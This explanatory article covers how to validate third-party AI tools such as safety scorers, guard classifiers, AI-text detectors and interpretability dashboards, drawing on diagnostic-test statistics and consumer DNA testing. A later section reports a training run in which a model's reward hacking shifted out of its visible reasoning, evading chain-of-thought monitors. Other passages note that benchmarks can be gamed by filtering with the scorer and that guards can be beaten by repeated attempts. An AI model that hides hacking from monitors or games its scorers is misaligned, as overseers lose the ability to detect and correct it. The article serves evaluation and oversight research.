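# Unvalidated third-party tools that interpret AI model outputs and internals

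## What these tools are and what it means to validate one

A downstream AI tool is a product or service that interprets a model's outputs, or the numbers the model computes to produce them, for users. Usually somebody other than the model's developer builds it. Some of these tools rate a model's answers for safety, some estimate whether a model wrote a given text, and some display what is supposedly happening inside the model. A tool is unvalidated if nobody has checked its results against an independent source of truth for the purpose people use it for. The results of an unvalidated tool may well be right, but users can't know whether they are.

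*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such tool, a safety benchmark run by the nonprofit MLCommons, turns a chatbot's answers into a grade for users. MLCommons sends the chatbot 12,000 prompts, a thousand for each of twelve hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and risky health or financial advice. A group of language models (an "ensemble") labels each answer as violating a written standard or not. The chatbot's score is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. MLCommons divides that by the score of a reference system, drawn from the best small open models, and converts the ratio into a grade. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 Good, from 1.5 up to 3 Fair, and 3 or more Poor. Excellent requires 0.1% violating answers or fewer, whatever the ratio. The overall grade is for nontechnical people with a yes-or-no question such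 as "Should I buy this system?", and MLCommons lists informing purchasers among the benchmark's aims.

The chatbot's developer has no part in the process after the chatbot returns its answers. Other people wrote the prompts, trained the models that label the answers, and chose the cut-offs between grades. The buyer sees only the grade, so a mistake at any of those steps looks like a fact about the chatbot.

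### The main kinds of tool

A wrapper is an application that sends users' requests to another company's model and presents the answers as its own service. Chat & Ask AI is a large wrapper, with more than 50 million claimed users. It connects to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. A wrapper can add hidden instructions or change which model answers, so the model developer's tests of the model alone don't automatically apply to the wrapper.

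AILuminate's ensemble is a safety scorer, a program that rates whether a model's output is harmful. The program is often itself a language model (an "LLM judge"). A guard classifier does similar work live, checking text before or after it passes through another model and blocking inputs or outputs that it labels unsafe. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard set the usual pattern, in which a language model reads a prompt, and optionally the response, together with a list of hazards, and outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe with the categories violated. Smaller companies make guards too. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents one from Fastino Labs that checks text for 14 categories of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model past its refusals) in a single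 pass. On nine benchmarks, it scored about as well as guards 23 to 90 times its size. Such comparisons are difficult because guards use different lists of hazards, and text that violates one list can be acceptable under another.

The same model can serve as a scorer or as a guard, which creates a problem for MLCommons. A developer with a copy of the AILuminate ensemble could place it in front of a chatbot, block everything it flags, and get a perfect score even if the chatbot isn't perfectly safe. MLCommons therefore keeps the exact models and the rule for combining them secret. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ensemble.

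An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates, from the text alone, whether a model wrote it. Many universities have used Turnitin's detector. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* quotes Turnitin's documentation, which warns that the detector can misidentify text and that nobody should penalize a student on its result alone. In July 2024, Turnitin stopped showing a number for any result of 20% or less. Other companies sell detectors directly to the public. The US Federal Trade Commission challenged one of these companies, Workado, over its claims about its detector's accuracy.

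Some tools interpret a model's internals. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that determine what it writes next. Individual numbers usually have no simple meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. The SAE doesn't label these features, so a person or another language model looks at passages where a feature was active and guesses what they have in common. A feature active mainly on passages about contract law, for example, might be labeled "contract law". One SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a pipeline in which language models write the labels and other automated methods score them.

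Neuronpedia has public dashboards where people can look up a feature, see its label, and test it on their own text. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* calls it an open source platform for interpretability research, the study of how models work internally. Besides SAE features, it covers 8.6 million neurons in ten models.

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in plain words, without relying on a stock of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the version that Anthropic now uses. Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to compare the verbalizer's output with, so the training uses an indirect test, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. A second model, the reconstructor, has to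 rebuild the original activation from the description alone, and the description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. A description can score well on this test and still contain falsehoods. In one case the verbalizer reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't.

A tool can involve more than one third party. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced that Neuronpedia hosts two verbalizers that Anthropic trained, one for Google's Gemma 3 and one for Meta's Llama 3.3. The model, the verbalizer and the website therefore each come from a different organization.

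Of these tools, trust scores for AI applications examine the model least directly. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, rates applications so that businesses can decide which ones their employees may use. Under the rubric it published in August 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025), crawlers collect public documents such as privacy policies, language models extract the relevant facts, and analysts review the result. Each application gets two scores out of five, one for the general maturity of the business, including its security certificates and funding, and one for AI. Two points of the AI score depend on whether the company trains models on what users type. The other three are for a certificate for managing AI systems, controlled access, and a model card (a document describing a model's design, training data and limitations), with one point for each.

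Companies earn no points for anything they haven't disclosed publicly. Cloudflare deliberately leaves out large-scale red-teaming, meaning attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, because it says this is hard to do consistently. The original rubric gave credit for having a model card, whatever it contained, but the current documentation, Cloudflare's *Application Library*, reserves full credit for comprehensive ones. ChatGPT's free tier scored 1 out of 5 on AI and its enterprise tier scored 4. Cloudflare attributed the difference to user data handling and administrative controls. The rubric doesn't require anyone to examine either tier's answers. Cloudflare offers the scores "as is" and says they are no substitute for independent analysis. A month later, Cloudflare (2025) announced that customers would soon be able to use the scores to block low-scoring applications.

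### Measuring a tool's errors

Medicine has had standard terms for this kind of checking for decades. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* defines a test accuracy study as one that compares a test's results with a reference standard, which is the best available independent way to establish the truth. For a detector, the reference standard is knowledge of who wrote each text. For AILuminate, it is the majority label from three human raters for each answer in a sample. Some AI researchers have adopted the medical terms. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, treats an LLM judge as the "index test", the test under examination, and uses a second, independent judge plus a blinded review by clinicians as the reference standard.

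Suppose that raters read 1,000 chatbot answers and find 100 of them harmful, and that a safety scorer labels the same answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Raters: harmful | Raters: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags | 90 | 45 |
| Scorer doesn't flag | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 67%. Someone looking at a single flagged answer needs the PPV, which depends on how common harmful answers are as well as on the scorer. Guard developers often report an F1 score, as Zaratiana and colleagues do. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, about 0.77 in this example, and its calculation leaves out the 855 harmless answers that the scorer correctly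 left unflagged.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where the tool's makers set its threshold. Ghosh and colleagues designed their ensemble to miss as few harmful answers as possible, and accepted a high rate of false alarms. Whether that is a reasonable choice depends on what the tool is for, which is one reason *STARD 2015*, the standard checklist for reporting test accuracy studies, includes the test's intended use.

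Published figures for a tool hold only for material like that in the study. A difference between the material a tool was tested on and the material people use it on is called distribution shift. Genetic testing has the same problem. In *The Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP™) initiative*, Teutsch, Bradley and colleagues (2010) warn that early studies of a genetic test often compare people known to have a disorder with people known not to have it. They accept such studies as proof of concept but consider them insufficient for clinical use until there are data from the whole range of people who will take the test. An AI-text detector that does well on raw chatbot essays and untouched human ones has passed the equivalent of an early study, but it may not do as well on half-edited drafts.

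### Three questions from genetics

Genetics offers a useful framework because it had the same division of labor, with one company producing the data and unrelated websites interpreting it for consumers. The ACCE framework for judging genetic tests, which the Foundation for Blood Research developed with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, takes its name from analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. *Introduction to ACCE* lists 44 questions under these headings. The first seven, which must be answered before the evaluation can begin, establish which disorder the test is for and the setting in which people will take it. On this view, a test can be called valid only for a specified use.

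Analytic validity is how accurately a test measures what it directly measures, which for a genetic test is the genotype. Clinical validity is how well the result detects or predicts the disorder. Utility is whether acting on the result leaves people better off. *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests* (Palomaki, McClain and Haddow, 2005) evaluates a test that couples can take to learn whether both partners carry mutations that cause cystic fibrosis. Its analytic validity was excellent, with laboratories correctly identifying about 98% of samples with a mutation and about 99.7% of samples without one. Its clinical validity was lower because the recommended panel covered only the most common mutations. The reviewers estimated that it could identify 78% of non-Hispanic white carrier couples and 42% of African American ones. On utility, the review found that methods and data to evaluate the screening's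 impact were lacking.

The same three questions apply to an AILuminate grade. Its analytic validity is how closely the ensemble's labels match those of careful people applying the written standard to the same answers. Ghosh and colleagues say this is the largest source of error they have observed, and that the margin of error can span more than one grade. They add that the reference system's score has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. This is only partly reassuring, because equal rates of false alarms don't cancel when one score is divided by the other. They pull every ratio toward 1, where the grade is Good. If 1% of a chatbot's answers truly violate the standard, against 0.25% for the reference system, the true ratio is 4, which is Poor. But if the ensemble catches every violation and also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers from both systems, the measured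 scores are about 2% and 1.25%. The ratio falls to 1.6, and the chatbot earns a Fair.

For AI tools, "validity for the claim" is a better name than clinical validity for how well the measurement supports the conclusion the user is told to draw. Here the conclusion is that a chatbot with a better grade will produce fewer harmful answers for the buyer's own users. Perfect labels wouldn't establish that, because contractors wrote the prompts to fit the hazard categories, each test is one prompt and one answer, and none of the prompts imitates an expert attacker. Ghosh and colleagues expect that such an attacker would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. To test the claim, somebody would have to compare the grades of a range of chatbots with the harmful answers that turn up in real use.

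The grade has utility if companies that consult it end up with less harm than companies that don't. They might, but they might also do worse if they skip their own testing because the chatbot got a Very Good. Teutsch and colleagues found that direct evidence of utility is rare even for genetic tests, so reviewers assemble a "chain of evidence" from accuracy to prediction to outcomes and judge each link separately. The chain is often incomplete. According to *Shaping public health policy in personalized prevention*, most evaluations of genetic tests stop at analytical or clinical validity.

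### Untested tools, bad tools and research tools

Teutsch and colleagues distinguish "Recommend Against" from "Insufficient Evidence" and divide the latter into encouraging, neutral and discouraging. In their hypothetical example, a test accurately identifies patients at risk of a dangerous drug reaction, but doctors often catch and treat the reaction without it, and nobody has studied whether the test improves on that. They would rate the evidence for this test as insufficient and neutral, even though the test is accurate.

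The same distinction applies to AI tools. If nobody has tested a detector on essays by second-language writers, its error rate on those essays is unknown and needs to be studied. If a study has found that it wrongly flags a third of them, the remedy is to stop using it on them. A lack of test results is not evidence that a tool works, as a vendor might assume, or that it fails, as a critic might.

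How much the missing evidence matters depends on what people do with the tool. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site is meant to speed up interpretability research, and calls interpretability "an unsolved problem". When Lin and Chanin fed SAE features into a verbalizer and got some passable labels, they published the result and admitted they had "no idea why this (sometimes) works". That's fine among researchers, since a wrong label leads to a failed experiment. Anthropic likewise reads its verbalizer's output for recurring themes, and tries to corroborate findings by other methods before fully trusting them. But if the same label appears on a compliance dashboard as grounds for approving a model, somebody will act on it without running the experiment.

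A few evaluators have begun to write this difference into their rules. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes three tiers of obligations for LLM judges in medicine, depending on whether they are used only for research, affect patients indirectly or are used in direct patient care. MLCommons is less consistent about its newer benchmark, which measures how well models resist jailbreaks. In its notes on draft version 0.5, it describes the evaluator's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", but on the same page it lists auditors and compliance professionals among the people who should use the benchmark.

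## How a tool can mislead even when its published accuracy is high

If a safety scorer has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and one answer in ten is harmful, about two thirds of its flags are correct. Harmful answers are probably much rarer than that in ordinary use. If a company runs the same scorer on 10,000 answers, of which 1% are harmful, the scorer would be expected to flag 90 harmful answers and 495 harmless ones, so about 15% of its flags would be correct.

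### Rare harms and false alarms

The scorer flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. That makes 585 flags, of which 90 are correct, so the PPV is 15%. Anyone who estimates the rate of harm by counting flags will get 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%.

The scorer is no worse than before. Only the material has changed:

| Outputs that are harmful | Outputs the scorer flags | PPV |
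|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

A vendor who tests the scorer on a set that is half harmful can truthfully advertise that 95% of its flags are correct, but only 15% will be correct for a customer whose outputs are 1% harmful. Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is also a poor guide. The scorer labels 9,495 of the 10,000 outputs correctly, or 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would label 99% correctly.

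Better sensitivity would barely help, because the scorer's PPV would rise only to 17% even if it caught all 100 harmful outputs. For half its flags to be correct, it would need a specificity of 99.1%, and for 90% to be correct, it would need 99.9%. To be 95% confident that specificity is at least 99.9%, a tester would need to run the scorer on about 3,000 harmless examples without one false flag.

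Whether a PPV of 15% matters depends on how the flags are used. If a person reads every flagged output, the scorer reduces the reading from 10,000 outputs to 585 and misses only ten harmful ones. If the company automatically suspends the user behind each flagged output, it punishes people for 495 harmless outputs.

This problem also affects consumer DNA tests for rare variants in the BRCA cancer genes, and researchers who run scorers on real traffic know about it. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a study of how training on example answers affects Gemini, Google DeepMind's safety team used automatic raters to score the model's reasoning and responses to 50,000 random user prompts. The team warned that many of the positives were probably false.

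### Correcting the rate

A company that knows its scorer's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flags to the true rate. Flags come from harmful outputs that the scorer catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

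In the example, that is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 / 0.85, which is exactly 1%.

The formula comes from epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the formula as a correction. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that flags healthy people as often as sick ones. The formula is undefined when J is 0 and magnifies small errors in the other numbers when J is close to 0.

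Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. People commonly report these judges' raw scores without adjustment, but the researchers point out that the raw score is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the scorer here, the error changes direction at a true rate of one third, so counting flags overstates harm when the rate is below that.

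The correction matters most when the raw rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used a language model to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those figures, the formula reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged. In the study, the largest shifts were likewise for pairs of reviewers with low raw rates, around 5 to 8%.

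A corrected rate describes the whole batch, so the company can't use it to find which 90 of its 585 flags are right. A rate can also be nearly correct even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommendation systems suggest items that aren't in the catalog. Its judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but most of these cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points.

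### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate on new material as on the material used to measure that rate. Lee and colleagues show that, if this holds, the correction keeps working even when harmful outputs become more or less common. They think the assumption is reasonable because evaluators typically use the same judge and instructions throughout. But the model that writes the outputs may change, and the new model's writing may be harder for the judge to assess.

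Suppose the company switches to a new chatbot that is exactly as safe as the old one, with 1% harmful outputs, but writes in a more clinical style that the scorer often mistakes for dangerous advice. Sensitivity stays at 90%, but specificity falls from 95% to 90%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the scorer now flags 90 harmful ones and 990 harmless ones, an observed rate of 10.8%. If the company puts this rate into the formula with the old specificity, it gets (0.108 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 6.8%. The new chatbot looks almost seven times as harmful as the old one, and people are more likely to believe the figure because the company has applied a correction.

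Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Applying the formula with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. This happened because both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. One judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53.

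Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but with one judge it left an interval running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that starts from human labels on each model's own answers, and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise, did better. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 13 to 15 points. On math questions, where the two models were practically tied and the judges' error rates looked similar for both, applying the same correction to both models still put Gemma clearly behind. Checking that the error rates look similar is therefore useful but doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. When the checks look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking whichever method gives the most favorable number.

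The correction can also produce impossible results. With a specificity of 95%, any observed rate under 5% gives an estimated true rate below zero. This can happen by chance, or because the estimate of specificity is poor. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalog was estimated from three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When there are no flags, the formula gives zero or less whatever the judge's sensitivity.

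When harm is rare, estimating the error rates well takes many labeled outputs. If the company measures specificity on 200 harmless outputs, the margin of error is about 3 points, which becomes about 3.5 points on the corrected rate. That is too wide to measure a true rate of 1%. Reducing it to half a point would take about 10,000 labeled harmless outputs. People could get the same precision without the scorer by reading 1,500 outputs chosen at random.

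Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge has the biggest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near one half and the judge is very accurate. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of answers, though one was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. For the rare and serious harms that safety scorers are supposed to measure, the corrected score will often be a worse choice than human labels alone.

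### Repeated samples

A 5% false-positive rate applies to every harmless item a tool checks, so the chance of at least one false flag grows with use. Suppose a tester uses a tool that flags harmful answers to check 50 answers from a chatbot that never produces anything harmful. If the tool's errors are independent, the chance that all 50 answers pass is 0.95^50, or about 8%, which leaves a 92% chance of at least one false flag. A teacher who runs 50 honest essays through an AI-text detector with the same error rate will probably see at least one student wrongly flagged for using AI.

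The scorer's false positives ruin any test that fails a model if the scorer flags anything. The harmless chatbot fails 92% of the time, and one that gives a harmful answer one time in ten fails 99.9% of the time, so a failure barely helps the tester tell which one they have. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% across 50 samples, the scorer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per answer.

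Misses add up over repeated attempts. If a guard classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone trying to get past it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

A tool's errors on repeated runs of the same prompt are often not independent. A scorer that misjudges text containing drug names may flag every answer to a pharmacist's question, however many times the tester asks it. Suppose a tool has a 5% false-positive rate and the tester runs each harmless prompt 50 times. If the errors are independent, a harmless prompt has a 92% chance of getting at least one false flag. If they depend only on the prompt, 5% of harmless prompts get 50 false flags and the rest get none, so the chance for a randomly chosen prompt is only 5%. But repetition then no longer helps the tester catch mistakes, because 50 flags on one prompt are no better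 evidence than a single flag. Real tools presumably fall somewhere between these two extremes, and a tester can't tell where from a published false-positive rate.

### Stacked layers

Many tools have several layers, each of which can go wrong. A dashboard might use an SAE to split activations into features, a language model to label the features, and a second language model to turn the labels into a sentence for a compliance officer. If each layer is right 90% of the time when its input is right, and the errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Each supplier can truthfully publish 90% accuracy for its own layer without anyone having to publish the 73% for the whole tool.

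When three layers are each right 90% of the time and all of them have to work, the chain is more accurate if their errors overlap. It is right 90% of the time if all three layers fail on exactly the same cases, but only 70% of the time if their failures never coincide. Independent failures give about 73%, which is close to the worst case. The final sentence may be right slightly more often than these figures suggest, because a later mistake occasionally cancels an earlier one.

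Guards meant to back each other up protect less when they make the same errors. Three guards that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss only 0.1% if their errors are independent. If they all miss the same requests, they will still miss 10%, and the second and third guards add nothing. Similarly, a majority vote of three judges that are each right 90% of the time will be right 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% if their errors are fully shared. Extra guards can also cause more false alarms. If each one wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, three with independent errors will together block 14%.

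Language models could share errors because they learn from much of the same text and companies often train them in similar ways. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* offers a small piece of evidence on a related worry, that a judge might be lenient toward models from its own maker. The judge came from the same company as one of the four systems it marked. Its net error was practically the same for that system as for the other three, at −4.1 and −3.9 percentage points. On one catalog the judge was stricter with its own maker's system, but that comparison used only 14 items. These results are mildly reassuring about favoritism but provide little evidence on whether two judges would miss the same things. Finding that out requires running all the layers on the same labeled examples and counting how often they fail together.

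### Training or selecting on a score

So far the chatbot's outputs have not depended on the scorer, but they do once somebody uses its scores to decide which outputs or models to keep.

Suppose the company deletes all 585 flagged outputs. Ten of the remaining 9,415 are harmful, so the rate of harm falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But the scorer can't measure the remaining harm, because it has already passed every output that is left. MLCommons keeps its ensemble secret for this reason.

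Choosing between models by their scores has a milder version of this effect. Suppose a buyer compares 20 chatbots, each with a true harm rate of 1%, by running the scorer on 1,000 outputs from each. The scorer will flag 5.85% of outputs on average, but typically only about 4.5% for the lowest-scoring chatbot, purely by luck. If the buyer then applies the correction, that chatbot's estimated harm rate will be below zero. Retesting it on fresh outputs would solve this.

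Training on the score is harder to undo, because the model itself changes. If a developer penalizes flagged outputs, a model can avoid the penalty by doing less of the bad thing, or by doing it in a way that the scorer misses. The score improves equally in both cases. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes this point about cheating in training: selecting against the cheating that developers observe might merely push a model toward cheating that they are less likely to notice. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.)

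Developers often read a model's written reasoning to look for reward hacking, or getting a high grade in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and separate from any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone monitoring those words would have concluded that the model was cheating less, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

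The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so even a perfect reader of that reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end. A validation study done at the start would have been accurate then but badly out of date by the end.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one pair of runs, and features associated with hacking measure it imperfectly. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize the content of a model's reasoning.

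Third-party tools can have the same problem, and their makers may never hear about it. If a vendor properly validates a scorer in January and a developer starts training against it in March, the January figures no longer apply to that developer's models. Someone would have to measure the scorer's accuracy again, using a reference standard that was not used in the training.

### Where the numbers have to come from

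The 90% and 95% in these calculations are invented, and algebra cannot supply the real values. The correction needs exact values for sensitivity and specificity, and *single test*, Bristol Vaccine Centre's guide to software for the Rogan–Gladen formula, acknowledges that these are very hard to obtain in practice. They can also be far lower than a vendor or customer would guess. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge found only about a fifth of the defect patterns that human reviewers found, which the researchers learned by having people read the transcripts.

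## What happened when websites interpreted consumers' raw genetic data

In consumer genetics, researchers have measured sensitivity, specificity and PPV directly, because they can check a DNA test by sequencing the same person's DNA. Companies such as 23andMe and AncestryDNA test the DNA in a customer's saliva at several hundred thousand positions and report on ancestry, traits and some health risks. The reports use only part of the data, but customers can usually download the rest as a raw file. Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues (2018) note in *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* that the file often comes with a disclaimer that it has not been validated for accuracy and isn't for medical use.

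The customer can then upload the file to another company's website. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* (Horton, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) reports that these services usually look up the customer's variants (differences from the standard DNA sequence) in free public databases and build a report from the entries, which may be out of date. The services can find health risks even in a file from a test bought only to learn about ancestry. Promethease, a popular service for health information, charged $5 for a report based on SNPedia, a wiki that summarizes research on variants.

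The websites that produce these reports assume that the variants in the file are really in the customer's DNA. Forbes' *Building A Bridge From Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Tests To Reality* describes a 23andMe customer, Matt Fender, who ran his file through Promethease. Promethease's report highlighted a variant that, if he really had it, would put him at very high risk of early-onset Alzheimer's disease.

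### The FDA's letter to 23andMe

By late 2013, 23andMe was selling a $99 test that estimated risks for more than 250 traits and diseases. The company said on its website that the test would help customers "take steps toward mitigating serious diseases", but said in the fine print that it wasn't for diagnosis, according to Pacific Standard's *How to Free Personal Genetics*. In November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered the company to stop marketing the service, which it considered an unapproved medical device. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes the FDA's complaint that it had no assurance that 23andMe had "analytically or clinically validated" the service for its intended uses.

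23andMe stopped interpreting 254 health-related variants for its customers. But *Open Window*, an article on public genome databases, points out that the FDA had also accepted that people should have unfettered access to their own raw data. Customers therefore kept their files after those interpretations ended.

Many consumers went elsewhere for an interpretation. *Consumer use and response to online third-party raw DNA interpretation services* (Wang, Cahill and colleagues, 2017) reports that demand for the websites grew after the letter. *Third party interpretation of raw genetic data* (Badalato, Kalokairinou and Borry, 2017) also describes more and more such websites appearing after regulation. It is hard to say how much of this growth the letter caused, because consumer testing was growing quickly anyway. 23andMe claimed just over half a million sales by late 2013, and by the start of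 2019 more than 26 million people had taken a test from 23andMe or another company.

23andMe brought back some health reports in 2015. The FDA authorized risk reports for ten conditions in April 2017, and later a test for three variants in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes that are relatively common among Ashkenazi Jews. Harmful BRCA variants greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and some women who carry one choose to have their breasts or ovaries removed. Horton and colleagues estimate that in the general population, the three-variant test would miss about 80% of people with a harmful BRCA variant. The raw file covered many more variants, but that data had not gone through the extra quality control that many companies apply to the results they report.

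### Why the chips misread rare variants

Most consumer tests use a SNP chip, which checks DNA at many preselected positions at once. A SNP is a common one-letter difference between people's DNA. The chip measures each person's DNA at each position. For each position, software then groups people with similar measurements and assigns the same letters to everyone in a group.

Suppose a laboratory processes 5,000 people together, and 2% of them have a certain variant. The data points for those roughly 100 people will form their own cluster, away from the main one, and the software can label them with confidence. If only one person in 100,000 has the variant, the batch probably contains no carriers. A single point outside the main cluster could represent a carrier, but it usually represents a non-carrier whose measurement was slightly off, because non-carriers are so much more common.

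Weedon, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants*, call this an inherent problem of the technology. Chips were first designed to detect common variants, but many later designs added rare disease-causing ones. Sequencing can serve as the reference standard because it doesn't determine a person's genotype by comparing their data with clusters of other people's data.

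### Checking the chips against sequencing

Weedon and colleagues compared the chips with sequencing in 49,908 people from UK Biobank, a large research project. For common variants, the chips' sensitivity, specificity, PPV and negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) were all above 99%. For variants with a population frequency below 0.001%, the chips reported 4,757 positives, and sequencing confirmed only 16% of them.

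The researchers then looked at harmful BRCA variants. The participants had been tested on one of two chips, Axiom or BiLEVE, with very different results:

| | Axiom | BiLEVE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 45,871 | 4,037 | 49,908 |
| Correct positives | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| False positives | 157 | 695 | 852 |
| Missed carriers | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Sensitivity | 33.0% | 50.0% | 34.6% |
| Specificity | 99.7% | 82.7% | 98.3% |
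| PPV | 16.9% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

The often-quoted combined PPV of 4.2% doesn't describe either chip, because BiLEVE tested 8% of the participants and produced 82% of the false positives. Even with Axiom, which had the higher PPV, about five out of six positive results were wrong. A specificity of 99.7% still led to mostly false positives because only about 0.2% of the participants had one of the variants that the chips tested for.

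The low sensitivity is just as bad for people reassured by a negative result. Another 137 participants had harmful BRCA variants that the chips didn't test for. In total, the chips found 37 of 244 carriers, or 15%.

Weedon and colleagues also checked cancer registries, a more direct test of the claim. People with a positive sequencing result had about four times the odds of a BRCA-related cancer (odds ratio 4.05, 95% confidence interval 2.72 to 6.03). For people with a positive chip result, the odds ratio was 1.31 (0.99 to 1.71), so their risk may have been no higher than anyone else's.

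Consumers' data came from different chips than UK Biobank's, so the researchers checked whether the problem carried over. They compared 23andMe data with sequencing data for 21 people who had published both through the Personal Genome Project. The 23andMe files contained 47 rare, harmful one-letter variants, and all 47 were wrong. The files also contained 34 small insertions and deletions that would probably disable a gene, and 25 of those were wrong. Twenty of the 21 people had at least one false positive. This is a small group of unusual volunteers, but the result fits the larger study, even though the chips came from a different manufacturer.

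Some of these errors appeared in several people's files. Nine of the 21 files wrongly showed two copies of the same rare variant, which causes a serious disorder of insulin production. A website with thousands of customers' files could in principle catch an error like that without laboratory work, since a very rare variant shouldn't turn up in 43% of customers.

### Patients whose doctors ordered a second test

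Tandy-Connor and colleagues searched the records of Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory, and found 49 patients whose doctors had sent samples between 2014 and 2016 to follow up a consumer test. The laboratory checked 43 variants and couldn't find 17 of them, which is the source of the much-quoted figure that 40% of raw-data results are false positives.

That figure comes from patients who had all shown a result to a medical professional who thought it was worth checking. Most people with a raw file never do that, so the figure isn't an error rate for consumer tests in general. It also depends heavily on the mix of variants. About 31% of the patients were Ashkenazi Jewish, and the laboratory confirmed all 13 results for the three BRCA variants common in that group, the same three that the FDA later let 23andMe report. Of the other 30 results, 17 (57%) were false positives.

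Of the 12 other BRCA variants reported, eight weren't in the patient's DNA and four were real but harmless.

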